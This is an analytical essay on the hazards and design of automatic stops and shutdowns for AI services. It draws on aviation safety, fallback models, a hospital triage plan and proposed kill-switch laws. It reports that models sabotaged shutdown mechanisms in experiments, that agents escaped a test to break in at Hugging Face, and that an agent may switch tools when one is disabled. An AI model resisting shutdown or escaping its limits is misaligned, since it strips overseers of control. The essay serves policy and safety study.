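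Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long job into short transactions and pairing each with a second transaction that compensates for it. If the job stops partway, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps already completed. For the duplicate payment, this would mean requesting a refund, which the supplier might refuse. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can send a correction, but the customer will still know what the first message said.

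*GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) applies similar ideas to language models. It proposes letting people undo an agent's action after seeing its result, and limiting the possible damage in advance when an action can't be undone. Both approaches depend on something still being able to act after the halt. If a monitor stops an agent by revoking all its credentials, the agent can no longer remove the lock on the shop's addresses or cancel a mistaken order. A separate program with narrow permissions could clean up instead, but someone would have to build it before the halt.

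Restarting an agent also requires a record of what it was doing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its own files on the instruction of a stranger who had no right to give it. This was not a harmful protective response, because no sign of danger triggered the shutdown, but the deletion destroyed information that the agent's owner might have needed to resume the work. In tests, other models have resisted being stopped.

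People can also trigger false trips to deny others a service. The damage depends on the same design choices as in an accidental trip. Suspending one user does less harm than suspending a whole company, and an agent that can resume from a checkpoint loses less work than one that has to start again.

Some safeguards stop agents when the safeguards themselves fail. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each action before it happens and to block actions when the review system is unavailable. This fail-safe rule prevents an agent from doing something dangerous without review. But if 500 agents rely on one review system, an outage will halt all of them at once, each at a different point in its task.

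## Does the lesson from aviation hold for AI?

The case for worrying about automatic AI stops rests on an analogy with older machines. It runs like this:

1. Protective responses have contributed to serious accidents.
2. They did so because of features that engineers can identify: a shared dependence, a trigger that acts on false signals, the lack of a safe state within reach, or many devices tripping together.
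3. Automatic stops in AI services have the same features.
4. Automatic AI stops will therefore sometimes cause serious harm.

The two 737 MAX crashes are enough to show that protective responses can contribute to serious accidents. The claim about features is also well supported. In one case the evidence is close to an experiment, because customers' connection errors stopped when AWS turned off the automatic removal of servers. The evidence is weaker for Air France 447, because nobody knows whether the aircraft would have survived if the autopilot had stayed on.

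The conclusion is easy to reach because it includes the word "sometimes". Suppose AI services make 10 million false trips a year, and one in 10 million does serious harm. That gives an average of one serious case a year, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. But the conclusion is too weak to settle whether a developer should keep a particular safeguard, which depends on how often the safeguard does harm and how much harm it prevents.

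Automatic protective responses can already cause harm in driverless cars, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while automatically responding to a collision. For chatbots and software agents, there is no well-documented case of an automatic block or halt seriously injuring anyone. The argument for these systems therefore has to rest on general theories of accidents, or on how closely AI stops resemble those on other machines.

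### Safety features as a source of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general reason to expect such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, which leaves little time to notice a problem and intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such systems, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

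A safety device adds a part to the system, which creates more ways for parts to interact. One of Perrow's examples was Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Its designers had put a cone at the bottom of the vessel to spread out any melted fuel so that it could not collect and restart the nuclear reaction. Late in the project they lined the cone with zirconium plates as a further precaution. On 5 October 1966 a loose plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two of the reactor's 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt.

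The Fermi 1 accident supports the broader point that a part added for safety can cause the danger it was meant to limit, although the plates were not a protective response, since they had no trigger and took no action. The accident also shows why such faults are hard to foresee. An engineer checking whether the plates would protect the cone would have had little reason to ask where a loose plate might go.

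The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in the control of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a B-52 bomber that was monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications fault. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan argues that if the bomber had hit the base, commanders could have mistaken the crash for a Soviet attack.

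In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons why adding backups can make an organisation less safe. Backups can interfere with one another or fail together, as Ariane 5's identical units did. People may also neglect a duty because they assume someone else is doing it. And an organisation that feels protected may take bigger risks. For example, a software company might give an agent access to its payment system because a monitor is supposed to halt any misuse. If the monitor is less reliable than the company believes, the agent may be more dangerous than one with no monitor and no access to the payment system.

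In a 2017 blog post, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or the unexpected behaviour of a component whose main purpose is to improve reliability. AWS's health checks and the Facebook name servers that withdrew their own addresses both fit the second description, although the name servers did more to prolong Facebook's outage than to cause it.

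These theories are hard to refute. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow did not define complexity and coupling clearly enough for anyone to measure them. If a complex plant runs for 30 years without a disaster, a supporter can say it has not run long enough, and someone can usually find hidden complexity in a simple plant after it has a disaster.

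Hochstein's conjecture is easier to test, because a company could count how many of its major incidents involved a reliability mechanism. But almost every part of a large cloud service interacts with one, so many incidents will involve one by chance. A fair test would compare how often these mechanisms appear in major incidents with how often they appear in the service's ordinary operation.

### What a list of failures leaves out

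Even if Hochstein is right, reliability mechanisms may be well worth having. Suppose a service without them would have 100 major outages a year, and adding them prevents 95 of those but causes 6 new ones. The service now has 11 outages a year, and the mechanisms cause 55 per cent of them. An engineer who read only the incident reports might want to remove the mechanisms, even though they had cut outages by 89 per cent.

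Any collection of accidents caused by protective responses has the same gap. One way to correct for it is to look at a powerful protective response that has worked well. The US Air Force has one that pulls a fighter away from the ground. It takes control of the aircraft, as MCAS did when it pushed an airliner down.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system can fly the aircraft itself, because a warning is little use to an unconscious pilot.

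On an F-16, the system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If the path leads into the ground, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system waits until the last moment when it can still avoid a crash, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is climbing safely, and the pilot can override it at any time.

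Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio to recover. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

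- **Do no harm.** It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when a crash is otherwise about to happen.
- **Prevent collisions.**

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, explains what putting the system's purpose last means in practice. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground. It also stays off when it cannot establish that a crash is imminent, since pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them. The designers accept some missed trips in return for fewer harmful ones. This suits a device that acts only when the pilot has failed, because a missed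 trip leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system.

MCAS was designed with almost the opposite priorities to Auto GCAS. It acted on one sensor without checking it against the other, and acted again after the pilots had countered it. Waiting until the aircraft is close to the ground also helps Auto GCAS to be accurate, because few pilots would deliberately dive steeply at that height. Many protective responses can't be delayed in this way. A leak of hot air, for example, gets more dangerous with every second.

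Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pilot counts exceed the Air Force's early forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

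Calling an incident a "save" means judging what would otherwise have happened, and experts disagree about some cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* examines three incidents involving F-22s. These jets have a simpler version of the software, which enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, from June 2020, when the software pulled a disoriented pilot out of an inverted dive. In a disputed 2016 incident, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered manually.

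The FAA VAIL Project also states that F-16s have had no crashes of this kind in the more than eight years since they received the system. But in December 2020 an F-16 crashed in Michigan, killing its pilot, and the Air Force attributed the crash to spatial disorientation. The claim can be true only if that aircraft was flying without a working system. Even then, the death matters when judging how much protection the fleet has in practice.

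### Comparing lives saved with lives lost

There is little value in comparing the 13 pilots saved by Auto GCAS with the 346 people who died in the two MCAS crashes. The two systems had different purposes, Auto GCAS protected fighters with one or two people on board while MCAS flew on airliners, and neither figure accounts for how many hours the aircraft flew.

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data about disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study behind it "did not have denominators", meaning that it counted accidents but not the hours flown. After adding the hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred when pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, and that one technology could prevent more than three-quarters of them.

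A report for the FAA on fitting the system to light aircraft, by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, uses a measure called the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it.

A ratio below 1 means that the system makes flying safer overall. The risk with the system has three parts: collisions it was never able to prevent, collisions it tried to prevent but failed, and collisions it caused. Suppose a fleet would have 20 crashes in ten years without the system. With it, the fleet has 3 crashes that the system could not have prevented, 1 that it failed to prevent and 1 that it caused. The ratio is

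(3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.25.

A bolder system might prevent every crash the original designers had faced but cause 5 new ones, which would also give 0.25. LeClair and colleagues would not treat the two as equal. They cite the 737 MAX as evidence that proving a system prevents collisions is not enough, and hold that regulators should tolerate fewer collisions caused by a system than collisions it fails to prevent. That is partly an ethical judgement, because the bolder system would cause the deaths of people who had been flying safely to save others who were already in danger.

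Their proposed limits reflect this. The system could fail to clear terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but could create a risk of collision only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise. The limit near airports looks generous because, according to the FAA guidance they quote, light single-engined aircraft have about one fatal accident in poor visibility per 10,000 hours. The limit makes sense only if pilots escape most of the dangers the system creates, so the proposal also requires clear alerts and a way to disconnect the system immediately.

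Such limits are hard to verify by flying. If a system flies for *n* hours without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that errors occur less than once in 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours without one. LeClair and colleagues had 61.3 hours of test flights, so they recommend running large numbers of simulations as well. The military tests had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by autumn 2010, but the true failure rate could still have been as high as about one in 560.

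Frontal airbags are one of the few protective responses with good estimates of both the lives they saved and the deaths they caused. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that they saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, mostly in cars with early airbag designs. The periods differ, but airbags clearly saved far more people than they killed. Manufacturers still had good reason to make airbags inflate less forcefully, which they did from the late 1990s.

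No one has comparable figures for AI safety classifiers. A company can count how often a classifier trips and check a sample to estimate how many trips were false. It rarely learns what a blocked user would have done with the answer, or what a legitimate user lost by not getting one. It could learn more by first running a new classifier without blocking anything, then examining the requests it would have stopped. Randomly assigning users to stricter or looser settings, as in the defibrillator trial, would give better evidence. But this would be reckless for requests about biological weapons, where a single missed trip might matter more than all the others combined.

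### How AI services differ from aircraft

In most ways a halted AI service is less dangerous than a halted aircraft. An aircraft can lose speed and height, but when a chatbot stops mid-sentence, its user can rephrase the question, wait, or try another company's model. Engineers can restart the software from a saved copy, whereas a restart could not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5. The government-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026 disrupted work for almost three weeks but caused no known injuries.

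AI companies can also reverse their mistakes faster. If a new classifier blocks too much, a company can restore the old one within hours. The 737 MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA worked out how to correct MCAS.

These advantages shrink when other things depend on the software. A person asking for a recipe can manage without an answer, but staff at a hospital that uses the same model to sort emergency calls may no longer sort them by hand. An agent stopped partway through a task may leave a database half changed. In Perrow's terms, a single conversation is loosely coupled because somebody reads the answer before acting on it, while agents that act on each other's output without waiting are much more tightly coupled. Perez draws on the same theory to argue that lawmakers should treat failures in agentic systems as normal and prepare for them.

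In other ways, AI stops are harder to make safe than automatic protective responses on aircraft. Boeing's engineers could write down the exact condition that set off MCAS, but a classifier learns its trigger from examples, so nobody can list the sentences that will trip it. Its developers can test it on a large sample, but they may miss false trips that depend on wording, a language or a subject that the sample barely covers.

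People can also set off these triggers deliberately, unlike a bird that breaks an aircraft's sensor. Somebody who wants to stop a rival's agent could hide a few lines of malicious code in a web page that the agent is likely to read, and the classifier might then halt the agent for reading it. The same weakness can also cause accidental halts, for example when the agent reads an innocent article about computer viruses.

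The two cases also differ in scale. A false MCAS activation required a faulty sensor on a particular aircraft, so the crashes came one at a time, more than four months apart, whereas a flawed classifier update affects everyone who uses the model. If a service has 200 million daily users and an update raises the share who experience a false trip each day from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, another 800,000 people will be affected daily. Most will lose a minute or two. But if many organisations have given the same model urgent work, they may all lose access to it at once, with no time to help one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that institutions relying on shared models can fail together, but adds that this alone does not establish that a catastrophe would follow.

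AI systems may also work around a stop, which valves and circuit breakers don't do. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. In situations designed to put the models under pressure, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time. This difference from aircraft is a reason to worry more about stops that fail than about stops that work when they shouldn't.

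The claim that AI stops share the dangerous features of older machines is therefore partly true. AI services already have false triggers and correlated trips, and the correlation can be stronger than in any fleet of aircraft. Shared dependence and the lack of a safe state depend on what the AI is doing, and are rare in ordinary conversation. The harm from AI stops will depend mainly on how much urgent work people give to AI systems and whether they keep another way of doing it.

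### When nobody stops the AI

Even if all this is true, one could object that it concerns the less common failure. Perez offers the best evidence for that objection. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents of harm caused by AI, using a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis, roughly 80 per cent (about 970) involved no stop.

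Perez also examined cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means.

Fixing the protocol in advance prevented Perez from choosing categories to suit the results. Using two models helps catch errors that only one of them makes. But language models learn from much of the same text, so both may misread a vague news story in the same way, just as both of the Superjet's main sensor systems gave the same false reading. Agreement between the models is therefore better evidence of consistent coding than of correct coding. News stories may also omit a stop that took place, for example because a company quietly withdrew a faulty product.

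Some incidents are hard to classify even with full information. Cruise's car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, started moving again with her underneath, and stopped a second time because of a fault. Someone classifying the incident could reasonably record that the car stopped, that it stopped too late, or that an automatic response made things worse.

How incidents enter such a collection matters more than how they are coded. The collection contains only cases in which AI did harm, so it omits those in which a stop worked early enough to prevent any. Suppose AI systems get into 1,000 dangerous situations, and a stop prevents any harm in 900 of them. Of the 100 that do cause harm, 80 had no stop. Then 80 per cent of the incidents in the collection would lack a stop, although only 8 per cent of the dangerous situations did. This is the same error as judging reliability mechanisms by the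 outages they cause, but here it makes stops look rarer than they are.

The figures are even less informative about harmful stops. About 240 of the retained incidents involved some kind of stop, but the headline figure does not separate stops that limited the harm from stops that added to it. A false trip that delays a vaccine researcher for a week is also unlikely to enter a list of AI harms. Perez's data support the view that missing stops are a common problem in recorded AI incidents, but they can't show how common harmful stops are.

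Pilots also often fail to stop when they should. When an airliner's approach to the runway is unstable, for example too fast or too high, airlines require the crew to break off the landing and go round again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study which found that crews do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, even though they have the authority and the means. The industry responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore but leave the decision with the crew.

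The people who need to stop an AI agent often have no way to do so. Developers will have to build many of these stop mechanisms from scratch, so they can decide from the start what each one should do when its information may be wrong, as the designers of Auto GCAS did.

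## Stopping AI systems in stages: fallback designs and shutdown laws

An AI company that sees a sign of danger can do several things short of a full shutdown. Each action suits a different kind of danger and can do harm of its own:

| Action | Danger it suits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle the model | Harm that grows with the amount of activity, such as mass fraudulent email | Urgent requests wait in a queue |
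| Disable one capability | Harm that comes through one tool, such as payments | Legitimate users lose the tool, sometimes when they need it for repairs |
| Suspend some users | Misuse by people the company can identify | Innocent people who share an account lose access |
| Move users to a fallback | A fault in one model | Answers get worse, and the fallback may have the same fault |
| Shut the model down | Dangerous behaviour that the milder actions cannot contain | Everyone who relies on the model loses it at once |

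Throttling does little to prevent harm that can result from a single request, such as a question about making a weapon. It can also cause long delays. If a hospital sends 60 requests an hour and the throttle lets through 40, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, a new request has to wait an hour and a half.

Disabling a capability is more precise, but an agent may find another way to do the same thing. Perez notes that when an agent loses access to one tool, the program running it may retry or switch to another.

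A company doesn't have to try the milder actions first. If its staff spend ten minutes on each of the four before shutting the model down, an agent that needs 15 minutes to copy a customer database will finish long before the shutdown. When a danger is fast and hard to reverse, starting with a strong action and relaxing it later is safer.

Even a full shutdown of the model may not stop an agent. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies may control them. If the provider stops only the model, the agent's program can still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Perez therefore also suggests delaying the final effect of some actions, for example by holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping deleted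 files recoverable.

### Keeping a weaker model ready

Regulators could require AI providers to keep a safer, weaker model ready to take over. Suppose banks use a provider's newest model to screen card payments, and the provider discovers that the model approves any payment containing a certain phrase. The provider could move payment screening to an older model, warn the banks, and leave less risky work on the newest model while engineers look for the cause.

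A good fallback makes each stop less harmful, which justifies stopping on weaker evidence. A provider that expects a shutdown to leave hospitals without a service may wait too long for proof.

The fallback needs enough computing capacity. If the main model handles 50,000 requests a second and the fallback can handle 5,000, nine out of ten requests will fail, and automatic retries will make the overload worse. An older model often needs less computing power per request, so it could run on the machines the main model no longer uses. But loading the older model takes time, and investigators may need to isolate those machines if the main model has tampered with them. The provider should decide in advance whose requests to serve first.

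The switch can also fail because customers build their software around the way one model formats its answers. If the main model marks an urgent case with "2" and the fallback writes "urgent", a customer's program might reject the answer or file the case as routine. Sending 1 per cent of ordinary requests to the fallback every day would reveal many such errors, but the provider also needs to rehearse a complete switch to check that the fallback can handle the full load.

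Faults that both models share are harder to remove. Two models from one company may share training data, a login system and safety classifiers. The same trick may therefore work on both the older and the newer model, or both may become unavailable at once. A model from another company is likely to share fewer faults, but the customer has to test it and approve it for confidential data beforehand. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that businesses have such an alternative ready in case the government shuts down their usual model. For some tasks, a simple program or trained staff may be a better fallback than another AI model.

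### A hospital that uses AI to sort patients

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when their AI is unavailable. For a hospital, this would include sorting patients by urgency. Suppose an emergency department receives an average of 10 patients an hour, and 18 at its busiest. An AI system run by an outside company places each patient in one of five categories, from "immediate" to "can wait", and one nurse checks its decisions.

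Some triggers for stopping the system are simple, such as a notice from the provider or no answer within 30 seconds. To detect wrong answers, the hospital also sends the system 20 invented cases an hour, drawn from a large collection with known answers. Suppose a healthy system gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and its errors are independent. If one error were enough to stop it, the chance of a false trip in any hour would be

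1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

If the hospital instead waits for three errors among the 20 cases, the chance of a false trip falls to about 0.1 per cent, or roughly one every six weeks. A fault that raised the error rate to 25 per cent would still have a 91 per cent chance of tripping the system within an hour.

When the system trips, an alarm sends the nurse in charge, the senior doctor and a technician a single message that AI sorting has stopped. The message includes the time of the last successful check and an instruction for staff to follow the printed procedure. The technician tells the provider, since other hospitals may have the same fault.

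Nurses then sort patients by hand, helped by a simple program that flags dangerous pulse, breathing and oxygen readings. If each patient takes five minutes, one nurse can sort 12 an hour, which is too few at the busiest time, so a second trained nurse has to arrive within ten minutes. By then, three patients would have come in and the first nurse would have sorted two, leaving one in the queue. The nurses also recheck everyone in the waiting room, because the fault may have begun before the alarm. They start with the patients whom the AI judged able to wait, since its mistakes could have left them untreated.

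The simple program has to work without the internet, the provider's login system or the hospital's main server, because staff may disconnect any of these to contain an attack. The alarm has its own battery, and a printer produces a fresh list of waiting patients every 15 minutes. The fallback may also rely on staff who are needed elsewhere. If the second nurse also belongs to the resuscitation team, a cardiac arrest could leave the department with only one person to sort patients.

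Any nurse may stop the AI without permission, but only the senior doctor and the technician together may restart it. If a bus crash brings in 40 people just after a shutdown, the senior doctor may allow nurses to consult the AI for a second opinion, as long as a nurse assesses each patient first. Nobody at the hospital can override a shutdown by the provider, so the plan must also work without the AI's second opinion.

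Once a month, staff sort patients by hand for two hours, sometimes without warning. The AI keeps running where they can't see it, and a supervisor steps in if it identifies a critical patient they have missed. This lets staff practice working without AI at less risk to patients. Twice a year, at a quiet hour, technicians also disconnect the network, because sorting by hand might depend on it in ways that go unnoticed while it is on.

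Before restarting the AI, the provider has to find and correct the fault. The system then runs alongside the nurses without affecting anyone's care. If it makes no serious error on 300 patients, its true rate of serious errors is probably below 1 per cent. At ten patients an hour, this test takes 30 hours. But if only one patient in 20 is critical, the 300 would include only about 15 critical cases, so the hospital also needs to test the system on several hundred invented critical cases.

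The second nurse is probably the most expensive part of this plan. A hospital that introduced AI to employ fewer nurses may not have one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917. The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to:

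- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these actions. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a system interfering with an order to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor, so the government could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But it could not issue an order merely because it expected an incident.

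Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) promises a "graduated response framework", but under the draft bill the Secretary would only have to consider requiring milder measures when writing the rules. These include throttling, disabling a capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention that risk, although it requires the action to be proportionate to the incident.

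A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, and notify users "to the extent practicable" of how the order might affect them. The draft does not require the company to warn them before the stop. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft gives no such rights to a hospital that uses the model, even though a wrongful stop might harm its patients. Perez points out that the draft also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

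The draft bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to others.

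At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Other shutdown laws

Under the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must be able to stop it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The organisation must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

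According to Perez, no public authority has the power to use that stop button. Authorities can restrict or recall a system, and the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. Under the Act, the company with the duty to stop a system may also be unable to stop it. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's legal duties, but the original developer may still be running the model.

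California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered training, the model and any modified versions the developer controlled. The developer would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This provision was stronger than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act because it applied to the shutdown itself. But a developer may not know which customers run a water supply or an emergency department, so the duty would work best if customers had to report such uses.

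Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or withdraw permission to use it. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. South Korea's law, for example, lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but does not settle which agency should act.

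The total of 40 makes binding rules look rarer than they are. It includes 13 similar US state laws on companion chatbots, each counted separately. Without them, the share would be seven out of 27, or about a quarter instead of a sixth. The total also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which are not expected to bind as laws do. The gaps in coordination and restart matter more, because they appear even in the laws that require a stop.

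### A fast stop or a careful one

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the government to be able to stop a dangerous system quickly and with certainty. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Lieu's office, argues that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Critics fear that the power to stop these systems would become a danger. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the act to an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later. The article warns that mandatory switches would create a point of failure in banking, power and water systems and discourage foreign governments from using American AI.

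The comparison with the chip is only partly convincing. The draft would require companies to keep a way to stop their own models, but it does not give the government direct access. Anthropic was already able to withdraw two models within hours in June 2026. An attacker who stole shutdown credentials could still do great damage, so companies would have to verify who sent a stop command and whether that person had the authority. The worry about foreign customers is stronger, because the June order targeted foreign nationals.

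That order also shows how a government-ordered shutdown can go wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts, and argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

Rozenshtein also warns that barring a company's foreign employees from its models could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, which would be another shared dependence.

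A legal power to stop an AI system does not guarantee that it will stop. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill would still rely on companies to cooperate, and reports concerns that future models could bypass a switch. Models have already sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, though Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea of an AI locking out its controllers as science fiction. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it cannot alter, such as another company's power to revoke its credentials.

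Microsoft's September 2026 draft code for its models says that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would make a block more dependable, but the failure has to be visible. If the hospital's AI stopped sorting patients without telling anyone, patients could wait for hours.

Under one proposal, processors would stop by default and run only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. An agent could not keep running by ignoring a shutdown command, but a fault in the renewal system could halt every processor that relied on it.

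Measures that make a stop less harmful can also make it less effective. If hospitals are exempt, the dangerous model has to keep running for them, and an attacker with a hospital's password can still use it. If orders expire automatically, a wrongful order cannot last indefinitely, but a dangerous system might come back online because an official missed a deadline.

Advance notice involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an immediate shutdown would do 10 units of harm to users, and 30 minutes' notice would reduce this to 2. If the danger does 1 unit of harm a minute, the notice saves 8 units but costs 30. It is worthwhile only if the danger does less than

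8 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.27 units a minute.

If users already have a fallback that limits the harm of an immediate shutdown to 2 units, the notice has no benefit. Preparing fallbacks in advance can therefore protect users without delaying the shutdown, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not oblige the Secretary to require them.
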